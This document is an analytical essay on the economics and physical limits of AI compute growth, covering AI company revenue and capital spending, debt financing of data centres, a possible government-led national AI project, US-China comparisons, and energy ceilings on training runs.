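Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its revenue therefore covered its compute spending, although other costs left it with a small operating loss. But it has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, an amount equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

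For the industry as a whole, a rough calculation shows how much revenue investors need. Suppose companies spend $1.5 trillion every year on equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a return of 10%. Each year's purchases must then earn about $400 billion a year for five years. Once five years' worth of equipment is running, the total comes to

5 × $400 billion = $2 trillion a year

after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The true requirement is lower, since buildings last longer than chips and part of the spending isn't for AI.

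Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's had passed a rate of $25 billion a year by February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Their combined $93 billion is less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires. This comparison somewhat understates AI revenue, because other companies also earn money from AI, such as through Meta's adverts and Google's cloud business.

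Revenue growth matters more than today's revenue. *AI in 2030* found that the leading laboratories' revenue was tripling every year. If that continued, $93 billion would become $2 trillion in a little under three years. Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but even 47% a quarter is nearly fivefold a year. Demand doesn't seem to be limiting growth at the moment. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

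So revenue could plausibly justify spending of $1.5 trillion a year by the end of the decade. It is harder to say whether revenue could justify further growth in spending.

### Only a few doublings are left

Capital expenditure at the five big American cloud companies has grown about 70% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles every 16 months. The table below starts from TrendForce's figures, extends them beyond 2027 at 70% growth a year, and assumes that world output grows 3% a year.

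| Year | Spending ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.96 | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| 2028 | 2.6 | 2.0% |
| 2029 | 4.3 | 3.3% |
| 2030 | 7.4 | 5.5% |
| 2031 | 12.5 | 9.0% |
| 2032 | 21.3 | 15% |

Two doublings from the 2027 level would take AI spending to about 5% of world output. Total world investment, including houses, roads, factories and power stations, is roughly a quarter of output, so if the doublings continued, AI would take more than half of all investment by 2032. To earn the same 10% return on spending of $7.4 trillion a year, the industry would need nearly $10 trillion of annual income after running costs, about 7% of world output in 2030.

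Maintaining the recent growth in compute would require even faster growth in spending. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have acquired most of the world's AI chips, capital expenditure would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling annually.

Many financial analysts expect spending growth to stop much sooner. The average forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. But analysts' forecasts for 2026 were far too low at the start of the year, so the later forecasts are weak evidence that spending will level off at that amount.

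### Spending more than the business brings in

Until recently, the cloud companies could pay for data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI found that this cash was growing only 23% a year and projected in June that spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Spending overtook it in the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle's capital expenditure had already overtaken its cash from operations by June and Amazon's was doing so, while Alphabet, which owns Google, would reach that point in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital expenditure in the twelve months to March 2026, compared with about $26 billion a year earlier. All five companies remain profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its working life, while the buyer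 has to pay for it at once.

They now need outside money to keep growing. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and FactSet (2026) describes a wider shift towards debt, share sales and leasing.

Epoch AI's study of Anthropic shows how much investors are willing to lend for AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since agreed to lend nearly $50 billion, in two parts.

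In the first part, a company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the $30 billion but demanded 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last.

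The second part, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centres at five sites, where Google guarantees the rent. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing this way by 2028, which would cost about $700 billion at the first deal's price.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute. The evidence is good for 2026 and 2027, since much of the lending came before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But the guarantees don't remove the risk, because if AI sales disappoint, Broadcom and Google could lose chip orders just as lenders call on them to pay.

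The Bank of England gave a similar warning about the whole sector in November 2026. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also found that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

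Borrowing lets companies spend money before they earn it, so it can sustain growth for a few years. But AI must eventually earn enough to cover that spending, plus interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment if revenue doesn't appear, and that growth in training compute would then slow substantially.

### What happens when spending levels off

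The computing power that the world adds each year equals spending multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys. If spending stays at a fixed share of output, it grows only as fast as the economy, say 3% a year. Chips have historically given about 30% more computing per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives

1.03 × 1.30 ≈ 1.34

so annual additions would grow by about a third a year, compared with 2.5-fold now.

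Growth in the total wouldn't slow that abruptly, because each year's additions would still be large compared with the chips already in use. The next table shows a case in which additions grow 2.5-fold a year through 2027 and 1.34-fold a year after that. It starts with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, about two thirds of them that year. The last column assumes that one training run uses 2–8% of the total, the range estimated earlier, for 100 days at 35% utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

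| End of year | Total sold (million H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 138 | 2.6-fold | 2×10²⁸ to 7×10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 251 | 1.8-fold | 3×10²⁸ to 1.2×10²⁹ |
| 2030 | 604 | 1.5-fold | 7×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| 2035 | 3,200 | 1.4-fold | 4×10²⁹ to 1.6×10³⁰ |

In this case, a plateau in spending after 2027 would still allow a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The total counts every chip ever sold. If chips are usable for only six years, the figure for 2035 falls by only about an eighth, since most of the computing power would come from recent chips.

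After that, training compute would grow much more slowly than the industry is used to. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months at fivefold growth a year, but nearly eight years at 1.34-fold. Developers could temporarily speed up growth by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run. With a 26% share, Epoch AI's old guess, the largest run in 2030 would use about 10³⁰ FLOP, but a developer can make that increase only once.

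Nesov reaches a similar conclusion in *Slowdown After 2028*. He doubts that training compute can keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. He expects it to grow three to four times more slowly after that, so the growth seen in the first six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years to repeat.

The 30% improvement in computing per dollar isn't guaranteed either. If memory stays expensive, or chips approach the limits described in the previous section, a plateau in spending would slow compute growth even more. With no improvement, annual additions of compute would grow only as fast as the economy.

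### The case for spending far more

The opposing argument is that even an investment many times larger than today's would pay for itself if AI could do a good part of human work. Workers around the world earn roughly $60 trillion a year.

*GATE*, the economic model that supplied some of the assumptions about costs above, works this out in a loop:

1. Society invests in chips, factories and research, which increase effective compute.
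2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and lets more copies work on each task.
3. Automation raises output.
4. Society consumes part of the extra output and reinvests the rest in AI, which starts the loop again.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the total value of people's present and future consumption, with future consumption counting for less than consumption today. The rising cost of compute, described earlier, keeps the planner from buying everything at once.

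GATE's best-known result, reported in Epoch AI's article on lead times, is that the planner should invest about $25 trillion in AI today. That is about a fifth of world output and around 25 times what companies are spending. In the model, the economy also grows by about 30% a year.

The reasoning behind this figure is plausible, even though the figure sounds absurd. If equipment again lasts five years and investors need a 10% return, $25 trillion would have to earn about $6.6 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of what the world pays its workers. Anyone confident that AI will soon do far more than a tenth of all work should regard present spending as much too low.

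Epoch AI itself called the $25 trillion result dubious. The main objection is that GATE's basic version assumes the planner knows how much compute it takes to automate a given share of the economy, which nobody knows. Investors without that knowledge will sensibly increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each increase. Bigger projects also take longer, which slows each step. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

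GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and learns as results come in. Its developers expect this setting to produce more moderate investment. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out the supply and quality of data, uses a simple, fixed rule for which tasks AI takes over, and assumes that workers who lose their jobs either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave work for good.

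A more basic problem is that GATE describes what would be good for society, while private investors care about what they can earn. Suppose AI makes legal advice almost free. People who need a lawyer gain a great deal, and GATE's planner counts all of that gain, but competition may leave AI companies with only a small part of it as revenue. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid guessing how AI markets will work. The $25 trillion figure is therefore a poor forecast of private investment, even if the model is right about automation.

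The argument still matters because it shows how spending could exceed the limit of a few per cent of output. If AI starts to raise economic growth visibly, investors will expect more revenue, and spending could rise well beyond the figures in the table above. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year is the kind of early sign that supporters of GATE would look for, but $17 billion a quarter is still about 0.06% of world output, far too little to show up in growth statistics.

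### Slower paths to 2050

Studies of energy use give some idea of what could happen if the boom fades. In *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (June 2026), Fan, Wilson and colleagues project that the world's data centres will use between 1,800 and 5,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, across five scenarios that climate researchers use to describe how societies might develop.

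Fan and colleagues compared two periods. Between 2010 and 2017, people used far more digital services, but data centres became so much more efficient that their electricity use barely rose. From 2020 to 2024, demand grew faster than efficiency. For each period, the researchers calculated how much electricity use grew when a region became more digital, as measured by a United Nations index of online government. They used the two relationships as lower and upper bounds for the future. The uncertainty about efficiency and demand within data centres affected the results more than the choice among the five scenarios.

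The low figure would mean that electricity use grows about 5% a year from 2025, and the high figure about 10%. Starting from the IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, the low figure would mean growth of only 3% a year over the following two decades.

Efficiency gains would multiply the computing done with that electricity. If useful FLOP per joule rose tenfold by 2050, the low path would allow about 37 times the computing of 2025 and the high path about 100 times. A hundredfold improvement would raise the high path to about 1,000 times. By comparison, in the case above, where spending is flat after 2027, AI computing capacity already grows 30-fold by 2030. AI could also use a growing share of data-centre computing, so these multiples probably understate the growth of AI computing.

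Other projections vary even more over shorter periods. Fan and colleagues describe a study by Wijnhoven and Paccou in which AI's electricity use rises from 100 terawatt-hours in 2025 to between 510 and 880 in 2030. By 2035, the study's four scenarios range from 190 to 1,370 terawatt-hours, so in at least one of them use falls by more than half after 2030.

None of these studies is much help in predicting the largest training run. An index of online government is an odd guide to demand for AI, and it contains no information about whether investors will fund a $300 billion cluster. Fan and colleagues extrapolated from history partly because they worried that projections made during a boom would mislead them. They also cite Koomey and Masanet, two specialists in data-centre energy, who warn against long-term projections for technologies that change this fast. The studies do show that a long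 period of slow growth has a precedent. Data centres went through one in the 2010s, although rising efficiency caused it and demand never fell.

### How long could this last?

Private investment will probably keep AI compute growing quickly through 2027. Companies have already signed contracts for much of the hardware, lenders are willing to finance it, and developers want more than they can get. The main reason for doubt is limited supply. With high memory prices and waits for grid connections, some of the money could go toward higher prices rather than more compute.

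The years from 2028 to 2030 are much less certain. To keep growing at 70% a year, spending would have to pass 3% of world output in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and AI companies would need trillions of dollars in annual revenue to justify it. They could earn that much if revenue keeps tripling. Spending seems more likely to settle between 1% and 4% of world output before 2031, with the largest training run at 10²⁹ to 5×10²⁹ FLOP. After that, a tenfold increase would take most of a decade.

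Private investment could fund AI indefinitely, since slower growth wouldn't force a government to take over. A crash wouldn't necessarily end private funding either. If investors lost confidence at the end of 2027 and bought no more chips, the world would still have about 138 million H100-equivalents, many of them for sale or rent at low prices. A developer that gathered 12% of them for 100 days could train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

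## What would a national effort add?

People who call for a national AI effort often compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. As a share of the economy, both cost less than private companies now spend on AI.

### The historical yardsticks

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of American output in their peak years, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report. The 0.8% sometimes given for Apollo covers all of NASA, which spent about a third of its 1966 budget on other things. Total federal research spending peaked at 1.86% of output in 1964, according to Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40% of its output on its military.

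| Yardstick | Share of US output | Same share of 2025 output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Private spending on data centres, early 2026 | 1.4% | About $430 billion |
| All federal research, 1964 | 1.86% | About $570 billion |
| Military spending, 1944 | About 40% | About $12 trillion |

The comparison is similar for total costs. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, calculated that the whole lunar effort cost $28 billion in the dollars of the time. The same share of the 2020 economy would be $717 billion. The nine largest cloud companies will probably spend more than that in 2026 alone.

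A government that matched Apollo's budget today would therefore add little. To make a significant difference, it would have to pool chips that companies now use separately, put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, or spend a share of output normally seen only in war. Private AI spending could by itself reach even a tenth of American output, which is about $3 trillion a year, or 2.5% of world output.

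### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

The most detailed public estimate is in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, July 2025). Berg and Ho imagined the US government starting a project that combines private companies' chips and costs about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They assumed political support and looked mainly at the physical limits.

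Their first calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, which matches NASA's peak share of economic output. Hardware takes 80% of the money. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and that amount grows by 30% a year.

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $780 billion of hardware at first-year prices

$780 billion × 2.2×10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7×10²² FLOP/s

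Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, the hardware would perform

1.7×10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP

The second calculation involves no extra spending. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assumed that one project controlled nearly all of that hardware. By the end of 2027, the project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

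That figure looks somewhat high. With the 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation used in the first calculation, 27 million chips give about 1.9×10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to the article's main conclusion of a 2×10²⁹ FLOP run by the end of 2027. Such a run would be about 500 times the size of Grok 3's training run and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

### How much power would it need?

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City's average use. Their estimate is almost certainly too low.

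The power estimate starts with 1,275 watts for each H100 and its share of the server, adds 10% for cooling and other overheads, and reduces the total because newer chips are more efficient. The result is then multiplied by 40%, the utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. But a chip waiting for data still uses electricity for its memory and its links to other chips. In a large training run, chips can draw close to full power while achieving 40% of their peak speed. The site also has to be able to supply the highest draw.

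The 40% factor gives an implausibly low power figure for a real training run. It implies that each H100 draws about 560 watts, including the server and cooling, although the chip alone is rated at 700 watts. At that rate, the 16,000 chips used for Llama 3.1 405B would have needed 9 megawatts, a third of Epoch AI's own estimate of 27 megawatts.

Without the factor, the project would need

7.4 gigawatts ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts

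Nvidia's specifications imply that a fleet made up entirely of its new Rubin chips would need about 8 gigawatts for the same computing power, or 14 to 18 with typical overheads. But a pooled fleet would include many older chips, so 18.5 gigawatts is a reasonable figure.

The correction makes a single site much harder to build. Berg and Ho suggested powering the site with new gas plants planned for 2027, but those total only 8.8 gigawatts. Alternatively, the government could expand an existing project in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from nearby plants. They estimated that this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. For an 18.5-gigawatt site, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. A wartime government might manage to take 10% of Texas's capacity, but taking 29% of Pennsylvania's would leave the region with a large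 electricity shortfall.

The cost of power plants would not limit the project. Gas plants have recently cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, so 18.5 gigawatts would cost $37 billion to $56 billion, less than a tenth of the project's three-year budget.

The government could also leave the chips where they are, since those already in use have electricity. Berg and Ho considered a single site because it was the hardest case. A project spread over many sites would mainly need faster links between them.

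### Pooling and new money

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute four- to fivefold, equal to about a year of growth.

Private companies have since bought chips faster than Berg and Ho expected. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the world total will reach about 54 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. If the five big American cloud companies still own 71% of it, they will have around 38 million. Some of those will be abroad, but Berg and Ho expected only 27 million in the United States by the end of 2027.

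Suppose the government took half of the five companies' chips for 100 days and left the rest to serve customers. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP, over 200 times Grok 4's training compute, without buying any chips. This would use about 36% of the world's AI compute for one run. A private developer probably uses 2–8%, so the gain from pooling is between fourfold and eighteenfold.

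A government can make that gain from pooling only once, and it would matter more after the boom in private spending than during it. While the largest private runs are growing fivefold a year, the gain puts the national effort one to two years ahead. If private spending levels off and compute grows by only a third each year, the same gain puts it five to ten years ahead.

Pooling also costs more the longer it lasts. Companies buy chips partly with money they earn from running models. If the government takes half the chips for a few months, the companies lose some sales. If it takes half permanently, taxpayers have to replace much of the income and investment that now pay for new chips.

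New spending adds computing power more slowly because a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. A programme that began in 2027 would get few extra chips before about 2031. Until then, it would mostly bid up prices or take chips that companies would have bought anyway.

Electricity sets a rough limit on compute in 2030. EPRI and Epoch AI expected American AI to have 50 gigawatts by then. At the efficiencies projected earlier, using half of that power for 100 days would allow 5×10²⁹ to 8×10²⁹ FLOP, and using all of it would allow up to 1.6×10³⁰. Private developers acting alone will probably reach 10²⁹ to 5×10²⁹.

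### Which delays can a government shorten?

Permits and land are the easiest constraints for a government to ease, since it writes the rules. It can exempt a project from lengthy reviews, build on federal land or take private land, as the US did for the Manhattan Project when it forced homeowners to move.

Equipment is harder. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill its orders first. Berg and Ho note that officials used the law over 100 times during the Covid pandemic and that the Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating, called AAA. A project with priority would get its gas turbines years earlier, but other buyers would wait longer because a priority order doesn't increase turbine production. Past power plants of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. Berg and Ho think strong government support could cut this substantially,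 citing a very large gas-fired programme in Egypt.

Priority orders help least with chips. TSMC makes most of the leading ones in Taiwan, where American law can't compel it to prioritise anyone's orders. A government can pay for more factories at home, but they need specialised machines from a few suppliers and engineers who take years to train. Electricians and power-line workers are also scarce, but a government can move them from other projects much faster than it can train new ones.

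Test runs are the other delay that is hard to shorten. Before a very large training run, a developer usually trains smaller models to find problems that could ruin the large one. Going from Grok 3's training compute to 2×10²⁹ FLOP in under three years would mean skipping most of the usual intermediate steps. Berg and Ho suggest that this kind of work is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than OpenAI had expected.

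The Manhattan Project saved time by trying two approaches at once. Nobody was sure how to produce the fuel for a bomb, so the Army built uranium plants at Oak Ridge and plutonium plants at Hanford. Partly as a result, the project cost $2.2 billion, up from a first estimate of $148 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it. An AI project could likewise test several model designs at the same time, but it would still have to wait for very large runs to find the problems that appear only at that scale.

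### The United States and China

China's main advantage is electricity. It used a little over 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, about two and a half times as much as the United States. Its use grew by around 500 terawatt-hours that year, roughly as much as all the world's data centres consumed. That growth averages 57 gigawatts, enough for three projects of 18.5 gigawatts. A Chinese effort could get the electricity from China's normal building programme, while an American one would have to take electricity from other users or wait for new supply.

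The United States has far more AI chips than China. At the end of 2025, the five big American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute. The other 29% was split among China, other American companies and the rest of the world. Even if the Chinese government pooled every AI chip in China, it would therefore have at most about two-fifths as much computing power as those five companies.

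China's own chips are less efficient, and American export controls limit its access to better ones. Cheap and plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate, but it doesn't make up for having too few. Chinese companies have still built very large models, such as Kimi K3, despite the shortage.

The Chinese government also has more direct control than the American government. It owns the main grid companies and the largest banks, so it can decide where power lines go and which projects get loans. China's leading AI companies are mostly private and compete with one another, so the government would still have to force them to share their chips. The American government would need new laws or emergency powers for much of this, and would probably face years of lawsuits.

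A war over Taiwan might persuade either government to start a national effort, but it could also cut the supply of chips the effort would need. Berg and Ho give this as a reason their estimate may be too high. An American project that began during such a war would have to rely mainly on chips already in the country, so pooling those chips would become more valuable and new spending less valuable.

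### Will governments take over?

The best-known case that governments will launch such an effort is *The Project*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects some form of government project to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

He argues that AI will become too important militarily to leave to start-ups. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from determined Chinese spies, and that no government will let a chief executive control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Competition would also push companies to cut corners on safety just when mistakes became most dangerous.

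He expects officials to ignore all this until something frightens them, and then to move very fast. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research. The full project began more than two years later. In early 2020, American officials played down Covid, and within weeks Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of output. The Covid spending is good evidence that a government can find the money, but weaker evidence of how fast it can build, because much of it was financial support for households and businesses.

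Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government has to own the companies. They could work under contract, as Boeing does, or enter a joint venture more or less voluntarily. The military got Boeing's B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project, without nationalising the company.

Some of his forecasts have held up. He predicted that AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of roughly $93 billion a year. But he also expected Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, which it hasn't done.

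Others want a takeover for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that billionaires shouldn't control it.

One argument against a national effort is that the government can already buy access to the best models while investors pay to develop them. If it took over AI investment of $1 trillion a year, the federal budget of about $7 trillion would have to grow by a seventh. The government would also have to run, or at least supervise, an industry in which competition between companies has driven very fast growth.

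Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for government control in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. In the United States, computers and the internet stayed mostly in private hands, although the military paid for important early work on both. That history is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a government takeover of AI, but neither technology looked as dangerous to officials as advanced AI may look.

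The nuclear comparison may also be a poor guide, as Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, and the government was the only customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal energy research, which had several conflicting goals and depended on private buyers. The energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than either project, and people generally consider it less successful. AI has many goals and around a billion private users, so a broad national programme could easily turn out like the energy research. A project to train one enormous model would have a goal as clear as Apollo's, but officials would first have to agree that they wanted that model.

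The disagreement is mostly about whether a frightening event will happen while control is still practical. If capable AI spreads to many companies and countries before governments become alarmed, taking over a few American laboratories would achieve much less.

### What governments had done by late 2026

The closest thing to a national AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies for work on subjects such as drug discovery, new materials and the power grid. Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of US output would equal today. The money goes to many scientific projects rather than one huge training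 run.

Much of the money isn't new, either. Genesis awarded $320 million early on and invited applications for another $294 million, and IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* finds that most of this funding came from the Energy Department's regular budget. Companies and other partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to models, according to the Department of Energy (2026), so the government is relying partly on the companies' computers.

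The Energy Department's own supercomputers are small compared with private AI sites. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) gives their combined speed as more than 4×10²¹ FLOP/s. That figure counts low-precision arithmetic, probably in formats shorter than 8 bits, so the machines are probably equivalent to fewer than the two million H100s it implies. Power draw is a better guide to their size. Together they use about 230 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the power of Amazon's single site for Anthropic in Indiana.

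In other areas the government has mostly asked for cooperation. In May 2026, eight AI companies agreed to put their models on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An order in June encouraged developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

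In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). In October, Trump unveiled a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026).

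Talk of public ownership has gone further than these orders. The government already had stakes in Intel and US Steel when Trump said in June that he wanted to discuss stakes in AI companies. OpenAI then proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to news reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits but very little say over how OpenAI uses its chips, though Techdirt calls the proposal nationalisation.

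None of these measures pools companies' compute or lets the government take chips ahead of other buyers. They would make a later takeover somewhat easier, because officials are getting to know the companies and their models.

### How plausible is it in each decade?

The chance of a full national effort before 2030 is perhaps one in ten, because private money is plentiful and the government has chosen cooperation. A war, a disastrous AI-assisted attack or clear evidence that China was pulling ahead could change this within weeks. Quicker permits, federal land and cheap loans are much more likely. They would help several companies build more but wouldn't combine their chips.

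A national effort is most likely in the 2030s, with perhaps a one in four chance of happening that decade. If private spending has levelled off by then, pooling resources would put a country five to ten years ahead, and a government that wanted still larger models would have to pay for them itself. The government would also have time to build chip factories and power plants.

If the United States expanded its electricity supply at half of China's recent pace for seven years and used all the new power for AI, it would have about 200 gigawatts more for AI by 2035. The data centres would cost $6 trillion to $10 trillion, or 3–5% of American output each year, at $32 billion per gigawatt (based on Amazon's Indiana site) to $50 billion (Nvidia's estimate). If the government bought the chips evenly over those years and chip efficiency improved by 26% to 40% annually, they could together perform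 8×10³⁰ to 1.6×10³¹ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly 5 to 40 times the largest private run if private spending levels off after 2027. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much compute would suit a model with about 250 to 365 trillion parameters.

This case requires a 40% increase in American electricity supply, steady support through at least two presidential elections and enough chip factories to fill the data centres. The training run would also be large enough for signal delays between chips to become a problem. But the annual cost is a far smaller share of output than countries spend in wartime, and China already expands its electricity supply twice as fast as this case requires.

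From the 2040s on, a national effort is harder to predict but could matter more. Conventional chips may be close to their efficiency limits by then. If so, further growth in compute would have to come mostly from spending more and building more power plants, and governments can do both on a larger scale than companies. Whether they would want to depends on how valuable another tenfold increase in training compute would be by then, which nobody can estimate now.

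## What would a planetary commitment make possible?

If most of the world's economies diverted a large share of their existing money and electricity to computing, training runs could be only a few times larger than those one country could manage. If they instead built an energy supply many times larger than today's, the limit on the size of training runs would be thousands of times higher, but the heat from that much computing would warm the planet.

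### The world's energy budget

The world used just over 600 exajoules (billion billion joules) of energy in 2025, 1.7% more than in 2024, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy*. That is an average of 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Sharma's figure for 2024 is slightly higher and rounds to 20 terawatts. Both figures include all fuel, including the petrol in cars and the gas in boilers.

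Electricity is a much smaller amount, which can be estimated from the growth of solar power. Solar generation rose by a record 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026 Summary version* (2026) puts that growth at about 30%, so solar generated around 2,600 terawatt-hours in the year. GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025* puts solar's share of the world's electricity at a little over 8%, which implies that the world generated about 32,000 terawatt-hours in total.

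| | Average power, 2025 | Share of world energy |
|---|---|---|
| All energy | About 20 terawatts | 100% |
| All electricity | About 3.7 terawatts | 19% |
| Solar electricity | About 0.3 terawatts | 1.5% |
| All data centres | About 0.055 terawatts | 0.3% |

Data centres therefore use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of that.

### From energy to computing

Sharma turns an energy budget into a ceiling on computing with one multiplication:

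*Computing speed = share of energy used for computing × total power × η*

Here η is 10¹² useful FLOP per joule, the 2026 efficiency discussed earlier. The framework draws on the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 proposal to rank civilisations by the power they use. Humanity uses 2×10¹³ watts. Sharma's next level is a planetary civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times as much.

| Total energy supply | Share for computing | Useful FLOP/s | FLOP in 100 days | Human brains, very roughly |
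|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10¹³ watts (today) | 1% | 2×10²³ | 1.7×10³⁰ | 20 million |
| 2×10¹³ watts (today) | 10% | 2×10²⁴ | 1.7×10³¹ | 200 million |
| 2×10¹³ watts (today) | 100% | 2×10²⁵ | 1.7×10³² | 2 billion |
| 10¹⁶ watts | 1% | 10²⁶ | 8.6×10³² | 10 billion |
| 10¹⁶ watts | 10% | 10²⁷ | 8.6×10³³ | 100 billion |

Chips that are ten times as efficient would multiply every figure by ten.

The brain figures assume 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, the middle of the range given earlier. Researchers disagree about which events in a nerve cell count as operations, so each figure could be ten times too high or too low. Sharma uses brains only for comparison and doesn't claim that this many FLOP would reproduce a mind. At 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, chips need about 10 kilowatts to match a brain that runs on 20 watts.

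Sharma estimates that the world's AI computing in 2024 ran at 2×10²¹ to 10²² FLOP/s, at most 1/1,800 of what today's energy could support. Sharma concludes that the limit is how people choose to use energy, not how much they have. There is enough energy, but a share of all energy is a misleading measure of what a government could redirect, because chips run on electricity and a gas power station turns only about half of its fuel's energy into electricity. Giving computing 10% of today's energy would take 2 terawatts, more than half of the world's electricity. It would also take an enormous number of chips that nobody has made.

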